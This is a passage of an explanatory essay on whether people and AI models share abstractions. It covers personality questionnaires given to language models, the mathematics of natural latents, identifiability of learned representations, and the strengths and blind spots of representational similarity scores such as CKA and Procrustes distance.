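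*Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) treats comparing two individuals as a separate problem from comparing group averages. Noise mostly cancels out in the average of a thousand people, but it can easily reverse the order of two people's scores.

### Personality tests for language models

Many researchers have given language models personality questionnaires designed for people. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues tested whether the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 can be interpreted in the same way as people's answers.

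The researchers began with a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that over a million people had completed online, answering each item from 1 to 5. Some items ask about the opposite end of a trait, such as introversion instead of extraversion. Researchers reverse the answers to these items by subtracting them from 6. Both kinds of item should then have similar average scores. The difference between the two averages measures a person's tendency to agree regardless of content. Someone who always chooses 5 has a difference of 4, because the reversed answers all become 1.

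The average difference was close to zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for the other two models, which tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. GPT-4's tendency to do this was stronger than that of 89% of people, which is unusual but within the human range.

The second experiment used a newer 60-item questionnaire, the BFI-2. Each model answered it a hundred times, each time playing a different character, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga every day. The researchers then fitted several factor models to the answers. These are the CFIs for people and for GPT-4, which came closest to the human results:

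| Factor model | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One factor for each trait, fitted separately | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Three narrower factors for each trait | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| All five traits together | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Every figure in the table is below 0.95, including those for people. But the results for people and language models differed when the statistical model was made more realistic. Splitting each trait into three narrower ones improved the fit for people, and adding a factor for the habit of agreeing made it acceptable or nearly so. Splitting the traits made the fit much worse for GPT-4, and the calculation did not reach a solution for any language model with the extra factor. So the comparison failed at the configural level, as it had with the Tsimane.

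Cronbach's alpha, a simpler and common measure of how consistently the items of a scale go together, would not have revealed this. It was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for people, both above the 0.7 that researchers usually accept. But a high alpha shows only that something links the items, and for GPT-4 that was apparently not the five human traits.

The 2026 paper by Sühr and colleagues shows the mismatch on a single item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure openness:

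| Trait | Loading for people | Loading for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains. Openness therefore explains 36% of the variation among people and about 6% for GPT-4, roughly the same as neuroticism. The human figures come from 470 people, and the GPT-4 figures from 100 runs without characters.

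Methodologists who defend comparing groups without measurement invariance are mostly concerned with group averages. Their arguments help little here, because an average openness score means little if the answers show no sign of an openness trait. However, the results cover only three models, which are now several generations old, and newer models may answer quite differently.

### Why similar averages prove little

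Some studies have instead compared a language model's average scores with people's. This test is much too easy to pass. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's averages for the Big Five traits run from about 2.9 to 3.7 in one reference sample. A program with no personality will average 3 if it picks answers at random. It will also average 3 if it always answers "agree strongly" and half the items are reversed, because its fives and ones average to 3.

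A difference in average scores proves little, because someone defending the test can always say that the model has a different personality. Sühr and colleagues apply Meehl's standard that a theory should face tests it would probably fail if it were false. Finding five factors with the human pattern of loadings would meet this standard, because random or constant answers would almost never produce that result.

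A nomological network provides more such predictions. Theories of human intelligence, for example, predict how strongly reasoning should correlate with memory and with speed. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends building such a network before designing any test of a model's abilities. Freiesleben prefers this approach partly because researchers don't have to show that "reasoning" exists inside the model and causes its answers. It is also practical because a language model, unlike a human volunteer, can take hundreds of tests.

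A predicted correlation counts in favour of a shared trait only if the amount of training would not explain it equally well. Sühr and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that models that do well on one supposed test of intelligence tend to do well on others, but this may only be because developers used more computing power to train them.

### What would count as a population of models

Factor analysis needs variation, because if everyone gave the same answers, there would be no correlations to explain. With people, the variation comes from differences between individuals. It's unclear what should take their place when the subject is a language model.

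One possibility is to ask the same model many times. In the 2023 study, the models without characters gave the same answer to most items every time, even at settings that make their output more random, so factor analysis was impossible. In the later comparison of loadings, Sühr and colleagues had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers never varied. The remaining variation was between runs of one model. If one person answered a questionnaire a hundred times, their answers would also vary with mood and memory, but there is no reason to expect that variation to have the same loadings as the differences between 470 people. The low loading on openness is therefore good evidence that the human scoring does not apply to repeated runs of GPT-4, but it tells us little about whether GPT-4 has anything like openness.

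Giving the model characters to play creates more variation, but that variation comes from the character descriptions. Five clean factors would then show that the model had learned how traits go together in people, but not that it had a personality. This would still be relevant to the question of shared abstractions, because the model would have something like the psychologists' summary of human personality.

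The closest equivalent to a human sample would be many different models. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500, but many are modified versions of a few originals, so counting each one separately is like surveying a few large families and treating everyone as unrelated. Some are also specialised for tasks such as writing code, and may not belong in the same population as the rest.

Researchers also cannot assume that a test works the same way for all of these models. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law would raise a model's overall score, but few people would say that its general intelligence had increased. In factor-model terms, the training would raise the intercepts of the law questions only for the language model that received it.

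To use these statistics, a population of models would need clear rules for membership and enough separately trained members to estimate the loadings. The members would also have to differ in the trait of interest. Commercial language models are poorly suited because there are few independent ones and companies keep replacing them. Small networks are more promising because a researcher could train several hundred on different samples of data and treat each one as an individual. However, the loadings would then describe only networks made that way.

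## A proposed thermometer for abstractions

Psychologists infer a trait from patterns in people's answers, which can be misleading. Wentworth's abstraction thermometer would start with the environment instead. Given a detailed simulation, such as one of every atom in a gearbox, it would list the gearbox's abstractions, which ought to include how fast each gear is turning. The researcher could then look for those abstractions inside a person or a network, using a list made independently of either.

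Nobody has built this instrument. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell have worked out some of the mathematics of what it should detect, including a theorem about when one mind can be sure of finding its own summaries inside another's.

### Information that survives a distance

The algorithm would look for information that is still relevant far away in space or time. For gas in a sealed, insulated box, "far away" could mean an hour later, when collisions have erased everything except conserved quantities such as total energy. In a circuit, a resistor affects a capacitor elsewhere through its resistance, while noise in the wires drowns out the movements of the resistor's individual atoms.

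Wentworth generalised the idea in his Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose each player garbles a yes-or-no message 10% of the time. The message is correct 90% of the time after one player, 82% after two and 55% after ten, and eventually it is no better than a coin toss. The theorem covers any chain of variables in which each one affects only the next. The information that later variables carry about the first can't rise along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. Any information that survives indefinitely must be carried by a quantity with exactly the same value at both ends, such as the energy of the gas.

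Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out in their 2023 review that most everyday abstractions do not survive indefinitely. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone standing next to it but is irrelevant in another galaxy. They also noted that the theorem does not guarantee that the surviving information is small, although a compact summary was the goal. Wentworth conceded that he had once overclaimed on this point because he was relying on intuitions from physics.

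### What happened to the experiments

Wentworth planned three kinds of experiment, one for each part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. All three require a program that calculates which information survives at a distance. The obvious method averages over every uncertain variable in between, but the computation required grows very quickly with the size of the system. The answer can also be too large to store. If a chair consisted of only 100 patches of wood with 10 possible states each, a full table of their joint probabilities would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

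In 2021 Wentworth had a program that worked for linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes. He hoped to handle more complicated systems by treating each small region as approximately linear, but this failed within six months. A small region shows how quickly two nearby paths separate, but not where they go after they leave it. Chaos depends on how the paths later loop back, so local detail can't reveal which information chaos will erase. After those six months, Wentworth reported two theorems and listed the tests on large simulations as still to be done.

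Almost two years after the project began, Chan, Lang and Jenner were worried that it still had no major experiment. Wentworth replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he used experiments more to guide his own thinking than to convince other people. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it left the hypothesis without the evidence he had set out to collect.

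### Two conditions for a natural latent

In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell replaced "far away" with a simpler setup of two observations, X₁ and X₂, which might come from two places or two times. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

The first is mediation. Once someone knows Λ, neither observation gives any further help in predicting the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

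This is the local independence that psychologists assume in factor models, where extraversion mediates between the items on a questionnaire.

The second condition is redundancy, which means that either observation is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The paper's example of redundancy is the colour of a bicycle, which any small patch of a photograph of it reveals. Factor models do not require redundancy, and single answers on a questionnaire do not provide it, since agreeing with "I talk a lot" is not enough to determine how extraverted someone is. Long questionnaires come closer to providing it. If every item has a loading of 0.6, scores from two sets of three items correlate at 0.63, while scores from two sets of thirty correlate at 0.94.

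For a case that meets both conditions exactly, suppose a coin toss decides whether two envelopes are both red or both blue, and each envelope contains a card with the result of its own die roll. The two observations share one bit, the colour, and the die rolls are noise.

| Candidate latent | Does it mediate? | Can either envelope reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | No | Yes, trivially |
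| The colour | Yes | Yes |
| The colour and the first die roll | Yes | No |
| The first die roll | No | No |

The colour is the only natural latent here, apart from relabellings such as writing 0 for red and 1 for blue.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that any mediator contains all the information in any redundant variable. In the envelope example, anyone who can fully explain why the envelopes are alike must know their colour.

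Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as a pipe between the two observations. Information that appears at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so it can be read there too. To prove this, let Λ be a mediator and R a redundant variable, and suppose someone knows Λ but is still unsure whether R is 0 or 1. The two observations are independent given Λ, so the values of R calculated from each are also independent given Λ. If 0 and 1 were equally likely, the two calculations would disagree half the time. But they never disagree, because R is redundant. So Λ must determine R.

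A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so the theorem applies to it in both roles. Every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest complete explanation of what the observations have in common. It also determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents for the same pair of observations therefore determine each other and can differ only in how they express the same information, as a temperature and its logarithm do.

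### The guarantee of translation

Suppose Alice and Bob have each built a model of the same two observations. The models make identical predictions, and each has a latent variable that mediates between the observations. Alice wants to be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could calculate hers. She can't see inside Bob's model and knows nothing else about it.

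If Alice's latent is natural, the theorem gives her this guarantee because Bob's latent is a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that she has the guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob might be using the first observation, X₁, as his latent. X₁ is a mediator because anyone who knows it can learn nothing more about it from X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob might instead be using X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. The redundancy condition requires her latent to be a function of each observation in this way.

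The "only if" half is about what Alice can guarantee in the worst case, where Bob may memorise one of the observations. Two people could still happen to share a latent that isn't natural, perhaps because they have similar brains.

The guarantee also holds in only one direction. If Bob's latent contained the colour of the envelopes and a lot of irrelevant information, Alice could extract the colour from it, but nobody could reconstruct the irrelevant information from hers. Convergence requires both of them to use natural latents. The theorem doesn't establish that they would, and the paper's argument for it is plausible but informal: a mind with limited capacity should prefer the smallest complete explanation, and a mind that can't rely on any single input should track what several inputs reveal.

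### Measuring the errors in bits

Real observations seldom meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent falls short. The redundancy error is the entropy left over in Λ for someone who has seen only one observation. Entropy is the average amount of missing information: 1 bit for a fair coin, and 0.08 bits for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. The mediation error is the amount of information the observations still carry about each other once Λ is known. With these errors, the theorem becomes

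H(R | Λ) ≤ ε(mediation) + 2 × ε(redundancy)

where H(R | Λ) is the uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows Λ.

The paper gives the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates perfectly because it is the only connection between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant because both batches almost always give the same one.

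They may disagree when the bias is very close to one half. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the range where they may disagree covers about 6% of the possible biases. Within that range, the second batch leaves roughly 1 bit of uncertainty about the first median. Averaged over all possible biases, that is about 0.06 bits, and an exact calculation gives 0.058. According to the theorem, someone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's median.

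### Temperature as a natural latent

Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, and a precise measurement of either chunk reveals it. Because of chaos, the detailed motions in one chunk are practically independent of those in the other, given the temperature. So temperature is a natural latent to an excellent approximation in a container of fixed volume. If pressure can vary independently, Wentworth and Lorell use pressure and temperature together.

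Other variables meet only one condition each. A variable for whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C is redundant, but it leaves some of the agreement between the chunks unexplained. The exact state of all the gas between the chunks meets the mediation condition, but it can't be determined from either chunk. An alien physicist who tracked that state would still know enough to calculate the temperature.

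Regnault could trust two thermometers only if they agreed, and redundancy likewise requires two observations to give the same answer. But "hotter than 50 °C" meets that requirement as well as temperature itself does. Mediation gives a reason to prefer the full scale.

### When there is nothing exact to share

Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when some quantity always has the same value in both observations, and the observations are otherwise independent. A little noise is enough to break this condition. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) illustrates this with a single shared bit. In the envelope example, suppose that 1% of the time the printer ignores the coin and picks the second envelope's colour at random. The envelopes still share 0.955 bits of information, but every combination of colours is now possible, so one envelope's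 colour can no longer be inferred with certainty from the other's.

The colour of the first envelope is still an approximate natural latent. It mediates perfectly, and someone who sees only the second envelope lacks 0.045 bits of information about that colour.

With more noise, "what they share" can mean two different amounts. If the second colour is wrong 10% of the time, the envelopes share 0.531 bits of information. The simplest variable that fully explains the connection between them contains more, 0.873 bits, and neither observer can recover all of it alone.

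For quantities that vary continuously, the loss can persist even with plenty of data. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) considers two observations that follow bell curves with correlation ρ. Any latent that fully explains the correlation leaves at least one observer missing ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits that the other observation would supply. This loss rises towards half a bit as the observations become nearly identical. A loss of about half a bit also occurs when Alice and Bob each see a long run of flips of the same biased coin. Bob's run would double Alice's data and halve the variance of her estimate of the coin's bias, which is worth half a bit however much data she started with.

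Half a bit is a small loss if the observers share a lot. A thousand flips provide more than four bits about a coin's bias, and longer runs provide more, while the loss stays the same and affects only the last digits of the estimate. If observers accept a slightly incomplete explanation, the best compromise brings both errors down to about a fifth of a bit. But two short or very noisy observations may have no good natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two flips of a coin with an unknown bias, since neither flip comes close to revealing the bias.

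The cleanest form of the guarantee needs a latent that can be calculated from the observations. Some latents can't be, such as a coin's true bias, which flips only let us estimate. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a good latent of this kind exists, so does a fairly good one that can be calculated, but they withdrew it when colleagues found a mistake. *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) presents a proof of the same claim that AI models wrote and a computer checked. In this proof, the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771. Contributors soon lowered that limit to 96, but an error of 0.01 bits could still become almost a whole bit. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2, which would make the result far more useful.

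An instrument would also have to find these variables in data. *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that trains a network on samples of two variables to separate what the variables share from what is unique to each. This addresses the redundancy condition, but a natural latent must also satisfy the mediation condition.

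### Nearly the same predictions

Alice's guarantee assumes that she and Bob make identical predictions about the two observations. People and language models do not, so it matters whether nearly identical predictions are enough.

Natural latents are not robust in general. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) give a counterexample to the theorem they had hoped for. Alice and Bob watch a channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs another million. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

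Alice's natural latent is the entire message, which contains a million bits. Bob's is empty, because he sees no connection to explain. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, is only about 50 bits here, which is as much evidence as fifty heads in a row provide that a coin has heads on both sides.

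Alice and Bob arguably don't come close to agreeing in the ordinary sense, since a single message would almost certainly show which of them was right. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) notes that two agents could in principle settle such disagreements by experiment. The example still rules out a general theorem in which a small KL divergence, relative to the size of the system, implies similar latents. Wentworth and Lorell have found partial repairs. For example, if each agent adds a suitable amount of randomness to its latent, the two agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of a latent implies about the channel. But Wentworth and Lorell still have no version of their main guarantee that tolerates small differences in prediction.

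### Who decides what the observations are?

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Chan, Lang and Jenner show why with an example of two particles that are either both left of a line or both right of it. If the observations are the two positions, each reveals the side, so the side is redundant. A physicist could equally describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The distance doesn't reveal the side, so the side is no longer redundant, even though the particles have not changed.

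Wentworth replied that physics provides a preferred division, because things mainly affect their immediate surroundings, so a sensible observer divides the world into local patches. On this view, changing the description within one patch, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, is harmless, but a variable that mixes several distant patches is artificial. The critics were not fully persuaded, since the centre of mass is such a mixture and physicists use it routinely. Wentworth's answer is strongest for gases and gears, and it's much harder to say what the local patches of a debt or a friendship would be.

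A related objection is that abstractions depend on the questions people ask. A mind with limited memory has to leave out some relevant things, and what it should leave out depends on its purposes. A sailor who could remember one number about tomorrow's weather would choose the wind speed, while a farmer might choose the rainfall. A defender of natural abstractions can reply that wind speed and rainfall both belong to a common stock of abstractions, and that the sailor and the farmer select different items from it. Skiers can distinguish many kinds of snow without making "snow" ambiguous.

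The mathematics of natural latents supports part of each view. Given two observations, the natural latent is unique if it exists, and it doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. But a different pair may have a different natural latent, and the theory doesn't specify which pairs a mind should care about. A mind's natural latents therefore still depend on its questions, through its choice of observations. Two minds will have the same natural latents only if they are interested in connections between the same parts of the world.

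Some shared abstractions also fit the definition awkwardly. Someone who sees a rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor can count three objects, but can't infer the number three from any one of them. A defender of the definition could instead look for threeness across many groups of three things, but would then have to explain why those groups are the right observations.

### Information that nobody can use

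The theorems account for the amount of information but not the effort of extracting it. An encrypted message, for example, contains all the information in the original but is useless to anyone who can't break the code. Similarly, Bob's network could contain Alice's latent, in the sense the theorems guarantee, even if translating it would take longer than the age of the universe. Chan, Lang and Jenner made this criticism in 2023, and Wentworth agreed completely, adding that he had begun to work on how minds encode their abstractions. A practical test that finds no shared abstraction may therefore only have failed to decode one.

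### Guarantees for trained networks

Another branch of theory deals directly with the lists of numbers inside networks. A model is identifiable if its predictions determine its internal representation, apart from some specified changes such as rotations. Many language models and classifiers end with a step of this form:

log P(y | x) = f(x) · g(y) − log Z(x)

Here f(x) is the network's representation of the input x, g(y) is a list of numbers for the possible answer y, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. Stretching or shearing f with an invertible linear map and applying a compensating map to g leaves this sum the same, so no prediction changes. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2021) that, if the inputs and answers are varied enough, no other changes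 keep all the predictions the same. Two such models with identical predictions therefore have the same final representation up to an invertible linear map.

This guarantee holds for networks without requiring a natural latent. However, an invertible linear map can change which items are close together, so two models with identical predictions may still differ in whether they represent a dog as closer to a wolf or a jellyfish.

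Like the theorem of Wentworth and Lorell, the guarantee fails when predictions are only nearly the same. Nielsen and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that two models of this type can have very different representations even when the KL divergence between their predictions is very small. Suppose two models classify a photograph of a dog. One gives "wolf" a probability of one in a million and "jellyfish" one in a trillion, and the other reverses the two. Both are practically certain that the animal is a dog, and the KL divergence between their predictions is about 0.00002 bits. But the representations depend on the logarithms of the probabilities, and on a logarithmic scale a millionth is as far from a trillionth as it is from 1.

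Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well. They then defined a stricter distance between models' predictions, under which models with close predictions must have similar representations. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. So good predictions alone don't guarantee that models' representations converge, though those of larger networks may converge for other reasons.

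One such reason could be the training process. Developers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small corrections, each based on a random sample of the data. In *Proof of a Perfect Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2025), Ziyin and Chuang analyze this process in deep linear networks, where every layer computes only weighted sums of its inputs. They prove that two such networks end up with the same representation up to rotation, even if they differ in width, depth and training data. The match holds between every pair of layers.

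Most of the settings that would fit the data perfectly do not have this property. Randomness in training makes the networks more likely to reach the ones that do, so the convergence comes from how the networks learn as well as from what they learn. Ziyin and Chuang list at least six ways to break the convergence. The restriction to linear networks is also severe, because a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, and recognising a dog in a photograph takes much more than a weighted sum of pixels.

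## Similarity scores between networks, and tests of the scores themselves

The linear networks that Ziyin and Chuang analysed match exactly after one of them is rotated. Networks in practical use match only roughly, so researchers need a score for how closely they match. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, count more than thirty such scores in the 2023 survey by Klabunde and colleagues. Five are in common use, and they can differ widely for the same pair of networks.

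### Five scores

All five start from the two networks' tables of representations, X and Y, with inputs as rows and neurons as columns. The researcher usually centres each table first by subtracting each neuron's average from its column, so that the column averages zero.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares weighted sums of neurons. The researcher chooses weights w for the first network and v for the second so that the two sums rise and fall together across the inputs as closely as possible:

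ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv)

A second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, gives ρ₂, and so on until the neurons run out. The score is the average of these correlations. A popular variant, projection-weighted CCA, gives more weight to sums that account for more of the network's activity.

Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating one table onto the other as closely as possible, much as Gurven and colleagues rotated the Tsimane loadings to match those of American students. The researcher first scales both tables to the same overall size:

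d = min ‖XQ − Y‖

Q can be any rotation or reflection, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and at most about 1.41.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the two tables indirectly. The researcher measures how dissimilar each pair of inputs is within the first network, does the same within the second, and correlates the two lists. For a hundred photographs, each list would have 4,950 entries, one for each pair. Researchers often correlate only the ranks of the entries, from the most similar pair to the least.

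Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares relations between inputs, but uses inner products in place of distances. If Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of rows i and j in the first centred table, and Lᵢⱼ is the same for the second, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The inner product is large when two inputs differ from the average in the same direction. CKA runs from 0 to 1.

Neighbour overlap keeps only the identities of each item's k nearest neighbours. In the notation of You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, Nₖ(i) is the set of neighbours of item i, and the score is the average over all items of

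|Nₖ(i) in X ∩ Nₖ(i) in Y| / k

Jaccard similarity, a close relative, divides the number of shared items by the number that appear in either set. Two networks that share 5 of 10 neighbours have an overlap of 0.5 but a Jaccard similarity of 5/15, or 0.33.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated representations of n items share, on average, a fraction k/(n − 1) of each item's k nearest neighbours. For ten neighbours among 1,001 items, that is 1%. They also show that wide layers, deep networks and small samples can inflate other similarity scores, and they correct for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled pairings.

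### What each score ignores

In this table, "yes" means that the change leaves the score exactly as it was.

| Score | Relabelling neurons | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Any change that keeps distances in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| RSA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
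| Neighbour overlap | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries depend on details that papers sometimes leave out. The row for RSA assumes ordinary distances and rank correlation. The original 2008 version instead measured dissimilarity by correlating two inputs' activity patterns across neurons, and rotation can change that correlation. Neighbour overlap often uses angles to decide which items are close. In that case, centring the table can change the score, because angles depend on where the origin is.

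A similarity score that ignores too many differences will be high even for systems that really differ. For example, CCA gives a perfect score to almost any two networks whose layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs in the comparison.

A score that ignores too few differences will be low for equivalent systems. Some scores pair neurons in one network with neurons in the other and average the pairs' correlations. These scores ignore relabelling but not rotation. The two arrangements of dog, wolf and jellyfish described earlier differ only by a quarter turn, but their average correlation is 0 however we pair the neurons.

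Rotation isn't always harmless. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which each axis has a meaning, such as bright to dark, and rotating these would destroy that meaning. Even relabelling matters at a network's output. A classifier that called every dog a cat and every cat a dog would perfectly match a correct one under all five scores.

### Two examples on a line

A network with a single neuron places its inputs on a line, which makes the differences between the scores easy to see. Suppose there are four inputs, A to D. In one comparison, the first network puts them at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and the second puts them at 0, 1, 3 and 30. In another, the first network puts them at 0, 1, 3 and 100, and the second puts them at 0, 2, 3 and 100.

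| Score | 0, 1, 3, 7 against 0, 1, 3, 30 | 0, 1, 3, 100 against 0, 2, 3, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap (k = 1) | 1 | 0.75 |
| RSA (rank correlation) | 1 | 0.94 |
| Linear CKA | 0.90 | 0.9999 |
| CCA | 0.95 | 0.99995 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is best) | 0.33 | 0.01 |

Moving D from 7 to 30 doesn't change any input's nearest neighbour, or even the order of the six distances, so neighbour overlap and RSA both give perfect scores. The other three scores depend on how far away D is.

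Moving B from 1 to 2 changes its nearest neighbour from A to C. This hardly affects CKA, because almost all the variation in both networks comes from the gap between D and the other points. The overlap of 0.75 is also less impressive than it looks, since two unrelated arrangements of four points would average 0.33.

In both cases, neighbour overlap is more useful for testing whether two networks group animals in the same way, while CKA is more useful for testing whether both networks treat one animal as a complete outlier.

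### Sensitivity and specificity

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) looked for cases with known answers on which to test projection-weighted CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance. They argued that a good score should have specificity (it ignores changes that don't matter) and sensitivity (it responds to changes that do).

The specificity test used copies of BERT, a 12-layer language model, trained from different random starting values. Layer 7 of one copy should resemble layer 7 of another, but CCA placed the two further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network. CKA did much better, placing the two copies of layer 7 closer together than layer 7 was to layers 4 or 10 in the same network. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were four or five apart.

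For sensitivity, the researchers damaged BERT's last layer. They found its principal components, which are the directions along which activity varies, ordered from most variation to least, and deleted them starting from the smallest. Meanwhile they checked how well a simple classifier could still use the layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted the damage as detected once a score rated the damaged layer as further from the original than a copy trained from different starting values:

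| Score | Components deleted before detection | Accuracy by then (80% at the start, 50% by chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

So CKA can rate a layer as nearly intact after it has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

These tests assume that networks with different starting values are essentially the same. Ding and colleagues then cast doubt on this assumption by examining a hundred copies of BERT that had the same initial training, followed by further training with different random choices. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on trick questions, such as whether "the lawyer thanked the judge" implies "the judge thanked the lawyer". A score that rates these copies as different may therefore be detecting a real difference.

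The researchers therefore replaced the assumption with a measurement. They took the network or layer with the highest accuracy on some task and asked whether those further from it, according to each score, also differed more from it in accuracy. These are the rank correlations, where 1 would be perfect:

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values and layer | Matching answers to questions | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
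| Starting values and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Randomness in further training | Trick questions | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Randomness in all training | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Randomness in all training | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance, an old method that much of the earlier work on networks had overlooked, was never far behind the best score. More worryingly, all three scores failed almost completely in the last two rows, and the two that the researchers could compute for image classifiers did no better on blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures. The representations came from ordinary inputs, which may not reveal how a network will handle unusual ones.

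### When a few directions dominate

The formula for CKA explains why it missed so much damage. Suppose a network's activity varies along two directions, with ten times as much spread along the first. The variance along the first is then a hundred times larger, and CKA in effect squares the variances when it multiplies the two tables of inner products. Deleting the second direction lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.99995, while the Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.10. The average CCA drops to 0.5 because CCA counts both directions equally.

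None of these responses is right in general, because a direction with little spread may be noise or carry something important. In BERT, enough of these directions mattered that removing them lowered accuracy.

The same weakness lets a researcher produce a high score artificially. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted artificial data until they scored as similar to recordings of brain activity. Under CKA and some versions of linear regression, the data could reach high scores without encoding the variables of the animal's task. With reference data that had one large and one small component, optimising for Procrustes similarity reproduced the small one fairly early, whereas optimising for CKA reproduced it only when the score was already high. When the components were about equally large, optimising for any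 of the scores reproduced both.

Activity in language models is often concentrated in a few directions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that the largest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B never exceed 40. In models with such extreme values, one or two directions can account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. A CKA score between two of these models would mostly reflect activity along those one or two directions.

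A single extreme value can also distort the similarities used to calculate some scores. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which almost any two words, even ones picked at random, had a cosine similarity (a measure of the angle between two representations) of about 1.000. The cause was one position at the start of the text, whose activity was large enough to dominate the average across positions. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) traces inflated similarity between languages in two of Google's Gemma 3 models to a single dimension, which the researchers set to zero before making any comparisons. Centring removes whatever is the same for every input, but it doesn't remove an extreme value that varies between inputs.

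### Linear structure and the choice of score

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a theory of why some scores show more agreement than others. They assume that a network represents an object as a sum of its attributes:

f(x) = m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ + … + noise

Each a is the network's direction for one attribute, such as "furry", and each m is how strongly that attribute counts. The sum includes only the few attributes the object has. According to the theory, networks assign the same attributes to an object, but may differ in the directions, the strengths and the noise.

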